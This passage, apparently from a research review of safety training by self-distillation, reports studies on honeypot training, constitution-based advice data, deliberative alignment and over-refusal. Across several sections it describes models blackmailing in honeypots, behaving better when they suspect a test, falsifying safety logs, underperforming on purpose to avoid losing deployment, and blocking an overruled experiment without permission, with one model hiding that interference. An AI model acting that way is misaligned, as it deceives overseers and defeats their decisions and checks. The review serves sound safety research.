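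Developers can keep many difficult prompts in the training set by sampling more responses to them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this in several passes, giving harder problems more attempts each time, for example 2, then 10, then 100. The drawback in safety training is that a fallible judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the accepted responses on difficult prompts.

More sampling also can't add situations that are missing from the prompt set. Kutasov and colleagues found that small changes to prompts can help. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chats containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for answering them, but the models improved somewhat faster on the honeypots.

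### Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that honeypot training didn't improve results on a held-out automated assessment for many kinds of misbehaviour. They consider such training risky because it makes the honeypots less useful for detecting misalignment but doesn't reduce misalignment much in general.

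In one dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only the most easily reversible measures.

Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data. It wrote scenarios based on sections of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave, and then revised the prompts. It answered each one, guided by a steering prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely.

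| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Filtered honeypot responses | 15% |
| Filtered honeypot responses, sampled with steering | 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with 1/28 as many tokens, although none of its examples required the model to resist a temptation or use a tool. The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in an older version of the automated assessment. This is much stronger evidence that the model behaves differently on unseen prompts than a good score on near-copies of the training scenarios would be.

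However, most of this success depended on the final rewriting rather than on rejection sampling. Without the rewriting, training on the steered advice left the misalignment rate at 19 per cent, hardly better than no additional training. Rewriting resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI. The data still came from Claude Sonnet 4 itself, so a model can teach itself a great deal if it can consult written principles while revising its answers.

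A model's own rewriting may teach a behaviour less strongly than another model's. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a Qwen model to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down, rewrites by GPT-4.1 had a stronger effect than the Qwen model's own. But the model's own rewrites did less damage to its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In a later check, rewrites by another Qwen model preserved the score about as well as its own, while rewrites by a Claude model lowered it. Similarity to the trained model's usual writing seems to matter more for preserving the score than the strength of the teacher.

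Good behaviour can also spread from one subject to others in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's usual training with training on health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The scoring criteria covered the quality of the model's judgement in difficult situations, not just whether it refused.

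### Documents about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught principles, so they also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information in chat form.

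OpenAI got a much weaker result from a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing between good and bad actions. Documents with good choices improved the model's answers to closely related multiple-choice questions. But on tests of agents, the model trained on those documents did about as well as models trained on documents with bad choices or on no such documents.

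The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices without explaining a particular assistant's character, and OpenAI's later training covered only reasoning and coding. Anthropic trained on its documents and then on chat data that included a little safety training. The results suggest that stories about good behaviour don't reliably make an agent behave well, even when the stories give reasons for the behaviour.

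### Whether the effect survives later training

The effects of safety training also have to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model, some with constitutional documents and high-quality safety examples and one without, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout this training.

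Reinforcement learning that rewards only success can weaken the benefit of earlier safety training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned models on a teacher model's examples of persuasion, keeping only those in which an automatic auditor found no manipulative or otherwise misaligned strategy. It then rewarded the models for persuading people, whatever strategy they used, and the benefit of the filtered examples shrank as this training continued. Models trained on examples from one teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, still behaved better than models at the same stage that had not been trained on filtered examples.

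Even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. De la Fuente and Conmy took a Qwen3-32B model that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy, which had reduced its rates of lethal and self-copying behaviour in agent tests. They then fine-tuned it on its own answers to ordinary instructions. At the worst point it lost 88 per cent of the safety improvement, although its GPQA score recovered. A version also trained on documents about the philosophy lost at most 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run. In another model, De la Fuente and Conmy kept both the safety improvement and most of the GPQA score by mixing the ordinary answers into the safety training from the start.

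### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment shows a model written safety policies while it produces examples, then trains it on those examples without the policies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied this to a reasoning model that had no safety training. Before fine-tuning, the developers filtered the responses with a reward model that could also read the policies, so this stage is rejection-sampled self-distillation with a long steering prompt. They then used the same reward model to guide reinforcement learning.

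Giving the judge the policy lets it reject an answer that sounds cautious but breaks the rules, for example by refusing a permitted request. OpenAI reports that the resulting o1 model resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, and that it generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. In one example, o1 decoded a scrambled request for help avoiding the police, recognised the trick and refused. But o1 had gone through both training stages and could reason before answering, so the comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show what the supervised stage contributed.

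Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested the supervised stage alone on two open models with 8 billion parameters. They compared training on three kinds of response to the same harmful requests: a stock refusal, the model's own reasoning based on detailed rules, and the model's own reasoning based on a short principle with example cases. The table shows how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded after each kind of training. PAIR uses a language model to refine its prompts repeatedly, and PAP uses persuasion.

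| Training responses | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Stock refusal | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reasoning from rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Reasoning from cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Stock refusals gave the best protection in three of the four comparisons, but models trained on them also refused many harmless requests. Models trained on reasoning stayed more helpful, and reasoning from cases consistently worked better than reasoning from long rules. So examples without reasons can work very well on prompts where refusal is always right, but reasons matter more when the model has to distinguish between similar requests, such as an attack on a real website and a classroom exercise on a practice one.

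Jin and colleagues had only 500 training examples per model, and some of the case-based ones contained poor reasoning that led to compliance. They therefore turned to reinforcement learning that rewarded both the decision and the reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than SFT did in nearly every category of risk. Its SFT data was STAR-1, which relies on a larger teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how well self-generated examples would have worked. Google DeepMind found that SFT accounts for most of Gemini's safety behaviour, which suggests that the balance between SFT and reinforcement learning varies between developers.

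### When models recognise a test

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to train models against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a task. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises their findings. The training only partly solved the problem, and models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed this awareness, misbehaviour reliably increased.

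Training can look more effective than it is if the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If training's only effect is to raise the share of tests it recognises from 40 to 80 per cent, measured misbehaviour falls from 12.4 to 4.8 per cent, but its behaviour in real use doesn't improve.

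If the judge used for filtering checks only the action, it will accept samples where the model reports its results honestly because honesty is right, and also samples where it does so because someone might be checking. SFT then reinforces both kinds of reasoning.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked such reasoning during the training of its o3 model. Before any safety training, while o3 was learning to solve difficult tasks, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The table compares a late stage of that training with the released model, which had also received safety training. "Reasoning about oversight" includes thoughts about how someone might monitor, grade or reward the model.

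| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |

The first test's results look like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On the second test, misbehaviour and reasoning about oversight both became more common. These figures are for the released o3, not the models that Schoen and colleagues trained specifically against covert behaviour.

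The same problem affects honeypots. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original report on these scenarios, found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before that report appeared, so its scenarios couldn't have been in their pretraining data. But a model may still recognise an artificial scenario, especially after training on thousands of similar ones. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has influenced the test results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released Claude models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots.

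### Results in new scenarios

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the honeypots. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the honeypots, but the researchers caution that this score doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

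Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such situations. In one of their simulations, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader has overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

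The Claude models always told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs. This fits the idea that honesty carried over better than respect for human decisions, although the simulation doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing Opus 4.5 itself, so the rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

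Kutasov and colleagues note that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and that other companies' models may respond differently. They can't fully explain why several of their methods worked. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when later reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

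## Loss of variety and the effect of repeated rounds

In theory, a yes-or-no filter doesn't make a model's acceptable responses less varied, because it preserves their relative probabilities. Filtering again with the same judge would change nothing, because the judge would accept every response that remained. In practice, models trained on their own accepted responses often become repetitive, so the cause must be something the theory leaves out.

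### How the range of responses shrinks

Small samples lose rare responses. A kind of response with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from a set of 100 accepted samples 37 per cent of the time. It still makes up 1 per cent of the samples on average, because it is over-represented when it appears. But a model that exactly reproduced its training samples could never give the missing kind of response, so later rounds couldn't bring it back. If the developer draws 100 accepted samples from each new model, the chance that this kind of response has disappeared is 53 per cent after two rounds and 62 per cent after three.

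Variety can be measured as the chance V that two random responses differ in kind. If a model reproduces n accepted samples exactly, the expected value of V after one round is

V × (1 − 1/n)

With ten accepted samples per prompt, V falls by an average of 27 per cent over three rounds. With only one, all variety disappears in the first round. Real models should lose less than this, because they learn patterns that many prompts share. For example, in a dataset with one response to each of 10,000 prompts, a style of refusal with a probability of 1 per cent appears about 100 times. Responses that suit only a few prompts, such as a warning about one medicine, are the most likely to be lost.

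Malladi and colleagues studied this problem theoretically, using the filtered distribution as the target. They found that SFT can change the original model's relative probabilities for acceptable responses because it fits the frequencies in a limited sample.

Best-of-N selection narrows the range of a model's responses even with unlimited samples. Suppose half of a model's refusals open with a stock apology, and a reward model scores all of these slightly above the other refusals. The best of eight draws then opens with the apology 99.6 per cent of the time, however small the difference in scores. Repeated rounds make the selection much stronger. If the model learns the selected distribution exactly in each round, three rounds of best-of-10 have the same effect as one round of best-of-1,000.

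A sampling temperature below 1 also favours common responses. If the choice between two kinds of refusal is treated as a single step, a temperature of 0.75 raises the share of the more common kind from 75 to 81 per cent in one round and to 93 per cent in three. Top-p sampling can remove the least likely options completely.

Overfitting adds to these effects. The SFT loss keeps falling as a training example becomes more likely, even if the model already gives that response readily. Repeated passes over a small dataset can therefore raise the probability of its particular wordings and lower the probability of acceptable responses missing from the dataset.

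Prompts with no accepted response drop out of the training data. This narrows the range of situations the model trains on, even if its responses to the remaining prompts stay varied.

### Experiments on self-generated answers

The closest test of the method is Wu, Li and Liu's *Progress or Regress?* (2024). They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human solutions to mathematics, programming and commonsense problems. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers per problem, kept the correct ones and trained the newest model further on them. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6 to 53.9 per cent. Across the models and tasks, accuracy usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

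Wu and colleagues then measured the variety of Mistral 7B's answers by wording, by meaning and, for mathematics, by the equations used. All three measures fell over the rounds, among correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so a drop in mistakes doesn't fully explain the loss of variety. The researchers' sampling settings, a temperature of 0.75 with top-p sampling, may explain some of it.

After repeated SFT on GSM8K, the same model also became less accurate on algebra problems from another benchmark, and the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may have caused this. Overfitting to GSM8K could also explain both results, however, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

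### Coverage lost during fine-tuning

A model can give more correct answers on average while losing the ability to solve some problems at all. Malladi and colleagues measure this loss on problems that the starting model sometimes, but not almost always, solves within 16 attempts. For each problem, they estimate coverage, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, as 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the single-attempt success rate. They then divide the sum of the decreases in coverage after SFT by the sum of the increases. A ratio above 1 means that SFT reduced coverage overall on these problems.

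Suppose SFT lowers the success rate on one problem from 10 to 2 per cent and raises it on another from 12 to 30 per cent. Average accuracy on the two problems rises from 11 to 16 per cent. But the chance of solving the first problem within 16 attempts falls by 54 percentage points, while the chance of solving the second rises by 13. The coverage ratio is about 4.3.

In tests on OLMo-3 7B, the ratio was above 1 in 11 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The training examples came from outside datasets, so this result doesn't show how much coverage a model loses when it trains on its own responses. That loss might be smaller, because a model's own responses are closer to what it already tends to produce.

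### Self-distillation with a demonstration

A newer kind of self-distillation makes a model's outputs less varied for a different reason. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, ICML 2026) studied a method that samples several responses and uses a correct one as a demonstration. A copy of the model reads the demonstration and acts as the teacher, scoring every token of each sampled response. The student, which doesn't see the demonstration, learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Filtered SFT, by contrast, trains directly on the accepted responses.

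The teacher gives higher probability to responses that resemble the demonstration, which is usually of a common type. Suppose a model solves a problem by approach A 60 per cent of the time and approach B 20 per cent of the time. The table shows hypothetical probabilities for the teacher.

| Demonstration shown to the teacher | Approach A | Approach B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% |
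| Approach A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach B | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Three-quarters of the demonstrations use approach A and the rest use approach B, and both approaches are correct. Under the formula that Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive, the student's best distribution makes A 4.5 times as common as B, up from 3 times in the demonstrations. An exact yes-or-no filter would keep the ratio at 3.

They compared this method with GRPO on four sets of science questions. The table shows average scores.

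| Model and training method | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation improved single attempts, but the self-distilled models gained less from extra attempts. On questions about materials, however, the self-distilled Olmo model was still ahead with 16 attempts. In another experiment, a small Qwen model had to find paths through graphs that offered both easy and hard routes. The self-distilled version relied on the easy routes and failed when a test removed some of them. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from another model didn't solve the problem.

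The paper doesn't test filtered SFT, so it can't show that ordinary rejection-sampled self-distillation narrows a model as much. The bias it identifies comes from giving the teacher a demonstration. A steering prompt that contains an example refusal could have a similar effect, because the sampled refusals would tend to resemble the example.

### Confidence after training only on successes

Training only on correct answers might also make a model overconfident, because the training data contains no examples of failure. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, examined this by training models with STaR on MATH and testing them on new MATH problems and on GSM8K. They asked each model whether its answer was right and used the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as its confidence. They then measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

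| Model | MATH, before and after STaR | GSM8K, before and after STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.841 → 0.840 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.303 → 0.284 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.329 → 0.338 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.445 → 0.541 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.364 → 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.215 → 0.215 |

STaR had mixed effects on calibration in Yeom and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it consistently does harm. Calibration error nearly tripled for Qwen3-4B on MATH but fell by almost three-quarters for the same model on GSM8K, and most of the other changes were small. The results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, but they don't show that STaR usually makes calibration worse.

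### Model collapse and the role of a judge

Concern about repeated self-training grew out of research on model collapse, in which a model's output gets worse after it trains on text or images from earlier models. *No Model Required* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training on a model's own output gradually removes rare outputs and makes the rest less varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) cites work from the same period in which vocabulary and sentence structure lost more variety than meaning did. Other researchers found in 2024 that mixing real data with generated data could prevent collapse.

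Most of that early work trained models on unselected output. A good judge can prevent one part of collapse, the build-up of bad responses, by removing them in every round. But it can't restore acceptable responses that the model has stopped producing. A mathematics model could therefore stay accurate for many rounds while using fewer and fewer methods, and a safety judge could approve every response from a model that has only one way of refusing left.

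### Drift towards the judge's favourites

Selection by score steadily shifts a model toward higher-scoring outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a person picks one of K outputs and the model then trains on the picks. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the total factor before rescaling is e^(tr).

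The result after t rounds is what reinforcement learning would ideally produce with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model, so each round in effect weakens the penalty. If two refusals start out equally common and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as common after 10 rounds and about 148 times as common after 50.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop approaches the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest score, so the variety that remains depends on how many outputs share that score. A yes-or-no judge gives every accepted response the same top score, so the limit is the ordinary filtered distribution. If a reward model instead gives every response a slightly different score, almost nothing remains in the limit except the highest-scoring response.

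The experiments used an image model trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object. When the score was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose, the mix of objects still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. Similarly, a safety judge that is more confident about curt refusals than careful ones could gradually remove the careful ones without anyone intending it.

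People's preferences may also change as they get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that training only on chosen outputs can then amplify one output's small early advantage until the model produces nothing else. With enough reference data from outside the loop, the system settles into the same stable mix of outputs wherever it starts.

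### Llama 2's lost rhymes

In 2023, Meta trained the third version of its Llama 2 chat model only on the best responses sampled from the second version. The model improved overall but got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then began to include the best responses from all earlier versions, and says this solved the problem, though it gave no figures.

Meta described the problem as forgetting. Narrow selection could have contributed, because a reward model that gives little weight to rhyme would do little to preserve it, and poems may have been rare in the latest batch of samples. Adding older responses back into the training data would help in either case. ReST-EM instead limits the damage by restarting training from the original model each round.

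### Repeated training without a filter

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that repeated rounds of SFT rarely strengthen a model's habits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) If habits always grew stronger with each round, even a slight fault could eventually become serious. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, general misalignment, hopelessness and a superstitious belief in luck. They sampled responses from each model, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those responses, and repeated the process. Another language model scored how strongly each trait appeared, on a scale from 1 to 100.

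The traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 samples per round, a mystical and emotional style called "bliss" stayed at about the same level, in some runs for at least 20 rounds. Amplification, which Roe and colleagues defined as a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later, was rare and sensitive to small changes. The belief in luck grew in one experiment with 24 starting examples but nearly vanished with 26. When the researchers repeated that experiment ten times with different random seeds, the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. In a related test that trained models on documents instead of chats, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

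Models whose traits did grow usually became less coherent. The luckiest one ended up writing mostly strings of emojis, which any developer would notice.

These experiments used no safety filter, which explains much of the contrast with Ferbach and colleagues. Without a filter, nothing pushes a trait consistently up or down. Sampling noise can move it either way, and imperfect copying tends to weaken it because each round restarts from the original model. Once a judge prefers responses with the trait, selection consistently favors it. Roe and colleagues found that traits were reliably amplified when they repeatedly used DPO to train a model to prefer its own recent responses to the original model's. The effect mostly vanished when they restarted from the original model each round.

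The study is therefore good evidence against automatic amplification, but it provides little information about traits that a safety judge happens to reward, such as excessive caution. Good behaviour could also fade between rounds, as the seeded traits did, unless the filter keeps selecting for it.

### Stock refusals and over-refusal

A stock refusal is adequate for some harmful requests, but it serves people badly when the best response depends on their situation, as when a worried parent asks about drug overdoses. A good response might answer part of the question, ask what the child has taken, or give the number of a poison centre, but a model that has lost these options can only comply or refuse.

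This kind of narrowing can cause over-refusal even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a model refuses a sensitive but legitimate question 20 per cent of the time, answers it safely 60 per cent of the time, and gives dangerous detail 20 per cent of the time. A perfect yes-or-no safety filter removes the dangerous answers, which raises the share of refusals to 25 per cent. If the judge instead ranks responses by safety and puts refusals first, the best of eight draws is a refusal 83 per cent of the time. The judge has correctly picked the safest response, but its ranking does not account for helpfulness.

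Meta measured a similar side effect in Llama 2, which refused more harmless requests as Meta added more safety data. These refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Average helpfulness scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

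Narrow training might also weaken a model's defences against unfamiliar attacks. A model that has learned to refuse only plainly worded requests may not refuse the same requests when they are disguised. The mathematics and graph experiments are indirect evidence for this, because the models with less varied answers did worse on unfamiliar problems. But in the jailbreak tests by Jin and colleagues, training on stock refusals usually gave the best protection. It is still unclear whether loss of variety itself weakens safety.

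### Whether narrowing is the purpose

Defenders of the method can reply that safety training is supposed to narrow a model's behaviour, and for harmful responses they are right. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5 per cent of the time, an attacker who asks 16 times has a 56 per cent chance of success. Cutting the compliance rate to 0.1 per cent reduces that chance to 1.6 per cent. A flat pass@k curve, which is a drawback when success means solving a problem, is therefore desirable when success means getting instructions for a weapon.

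The reply doesn't justify losing variety among acceptable responses, because an exact filter removes harmful responses without this loss. A developer should measure the removal of harmful responses and the loss of variety separately, by recording how often the model complies with harmful requests and how many different kinds of useful response it gives to sensitive ones.

Measures of variety based on individual tokens can mislead. In the science experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, the self-distilled models chose tokens less predictably than the GRPO models, yet solved fewer new problems when given extra attempts. A model can word the same answer in many ways, so a useful measure has to compare what the responses do.

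### Ways to preserve useful variety

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples from the current model at a temperature that keeps them varied. The right temperature changes as training proceeds, and Meta had to readjust it between versions of Llama 2. Fresh samples also reduce overfitting to a fixed dataset, but they can't recover a response that the current model no longer gives.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) proposes sampling solutions that take deliberately different approaches. In safety training, a developer could ask for one response that explains the danger, another that suggests a legal alternative, and a third that asks about the user's purpose. These instructions are steering prompts, so the developer would need to check that they don't introduce unwanted habits into the responses.

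Mixing in data from earlier rounds can bring back lost responses. If 20 of the 100 examples in each round come from the original model's accepted responses, a kind of response that makes up 1 per cent of those has an 18 per cent chance of reappearing in each round, even if the newest model never gives it. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data if the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs in each comparison. When they trained the image model on one-third selected images and two-thirds real ones, the mix of objects stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

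In safety training, the reference data must also be safe. If two-thirds of a training set were unfiltered responses from the model in the earlier example, which complies with a harmful request 80 per cent of the time, more than half of the set would be compliance with that request. Reference data also offers limited protection against a hostile judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't stop malicious selection from steering an image model.

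Developers can also change how the model learns from its examples. TailSFT, which Malladi and colleagues propose, skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since training began, in each batch, to concentrate on those the model hasn't learned yet. In 15 of 18 tests, it raised the chance of a correct answer within 16 attempts compared with ordinary SFT, in one case from 24 to 41 per cent. Single-attempt accuracy rose in some tests and fell in others. TailSFT could therefore be a poor choice for training refusals, which have to work on the first attempt, but a better one for a model that will go on to reinforcement learning.

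Yeom and colleagues' method, EpiCaR, trains a model on its correct solutions and also teaches it to label all its sampled answers, including the rejected ones, as right or wrong. On MATH, this cut the calibration error of Llama 3 3B from 0.376 to 0.108, but Qwen3-1.7B's error rose from 0.101 to 0.297. A safety version could teach a model to recognise its own unsafe drafts without training it to write them.

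Benign examples are the most direct remedy for over-refusal, provided they closely resemble the harmful prompts. Meta's training mixture contained about 900,000 helpfulness examples and at most 100,000 safety examples, and the model still refused more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Ordinary questions about recipes or holidays teach a model little about which requests to refuse. A better set would pair a request to break into someone else's account with one from a user locked out of their own. The judge would have to reject needless refusals of the second request as firmly as compliance with the first.

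## How other training methods fare on the same limits

Some of these limits may come from filtering and fine-tuning, and others from training a model on its own output in any form. Comparing the method with three alternatives helps separate the two kinds. Reinforcement learning can make rejected responses less likely as well as accepted ones more likely. On-policy distillation corrects the model's own responses token by token. Distillation from a stronger model trains the student on responses it might never write itself.

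### Reinforcement learning and rejected responses

In mathematics, penalising rejected responses brings only a small advantage when a model gets one attempt per problem. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares several algorithms with RAFT, a form of rejection sampling that draws four responses to each problem and uses the updated model in each new round. RAFT++ adds two corrections from PPO. It reweights samples generated before the model's latest updates, and it limits the effect of any reweighting. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

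| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, with penalties for wrong answers | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, and on Llama even plain RAFT beat REINFORCE. Xiong and colleagues found that REINFORCE suffered from problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. GRPO ignores such problems because it weights each response by

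(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight responses pass and the rewards are 1 and 0, GRPO gives each accepted response a weight of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail judge, GRPO therefore learns from failures only on prompts where the model also succeeds. Like filtering, it learns nothing from a harmful request that the model fulfils in every sample. Graded rewards avoid this because one bad response can score higher than another, but they depend on the judge to rank bad responses sensibly.

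The two approaches differ more in variety. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell quickly, and GRPO overtook it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems, using fresh samples throughout training.

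Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct answers raised its accuracy when it had one attempt per problem, but with more than eight attempts it did worse than the original model. Training it only on wrong answers kept its entropy close to the original level, and the resulting model matched or beat the original at every number of attempts up to 256.

The results for Qwen3-4B are more relevant to safety, because the model already had the ability the researchers wanted to bring out. With its long "thinking" mode on, it solved 94.5 per cent of MATH test problems in one attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. It reached 94.0 per cent when they penalised wrong answers and 93.9 per cent with GRPO, but rewarding only correct answers didn't improve it. They conclude that rewarding successes strengthens the model's dominant way of answering. If the same holds for refusals, filtered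 fine-tuning could be a poor way to bring out safety knowledge that a model has but rarely uses.

With unlimited samples, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones would at first change the model in the same direction. The shares of right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the first lowers the second. With few samples, however, rewarding one correct answer makes all other answers less likely, including correct ones that the developer happened not to draw. Penalising a wrong answer makes all other answers more likely, especially those that were already likely.

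In the earlier refusal example, the model complies 80 per cent of the time, and curt refusals are three times as common as careful ones. One large step (step size 1) that rewards a single curt refusal cuts compliance to 47 per cent but makes curt refusals 7.4 times as common as careful ones. Three steps that each penalise compliance cut it to 51 per cent and raise the ratio of curt to careful refusals only to 4.7.

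In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training on right answers to multiple-choice questions did little to reduce the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers did reduce it, and near misses had the largest effect. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. In safety training, a near miss could be a response that warns about fraud and then drafts the scam email anyway, and a filter that rejects this response discards one of the most useful examples.

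Penalties also make a judge's mistakes more harmful. When a judge wrongly rejects a careful refusal, filtering only drops that example, but reinforcement learning with penalties makes careful refusals less likely. The experiments with penalties used answer keys, which seldom produce such errors.

### Token-by-token correction from an instructed copy

On-policy distillation for safety usually starts with two copies of one model. The student sees only the user's prompt and writes a response. The teacher, a frozen copy, reads the same prompt with a safety instruction added. At each token of the student's response, training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the next token. For a prompt x, an instruction c and a response y, the loss is

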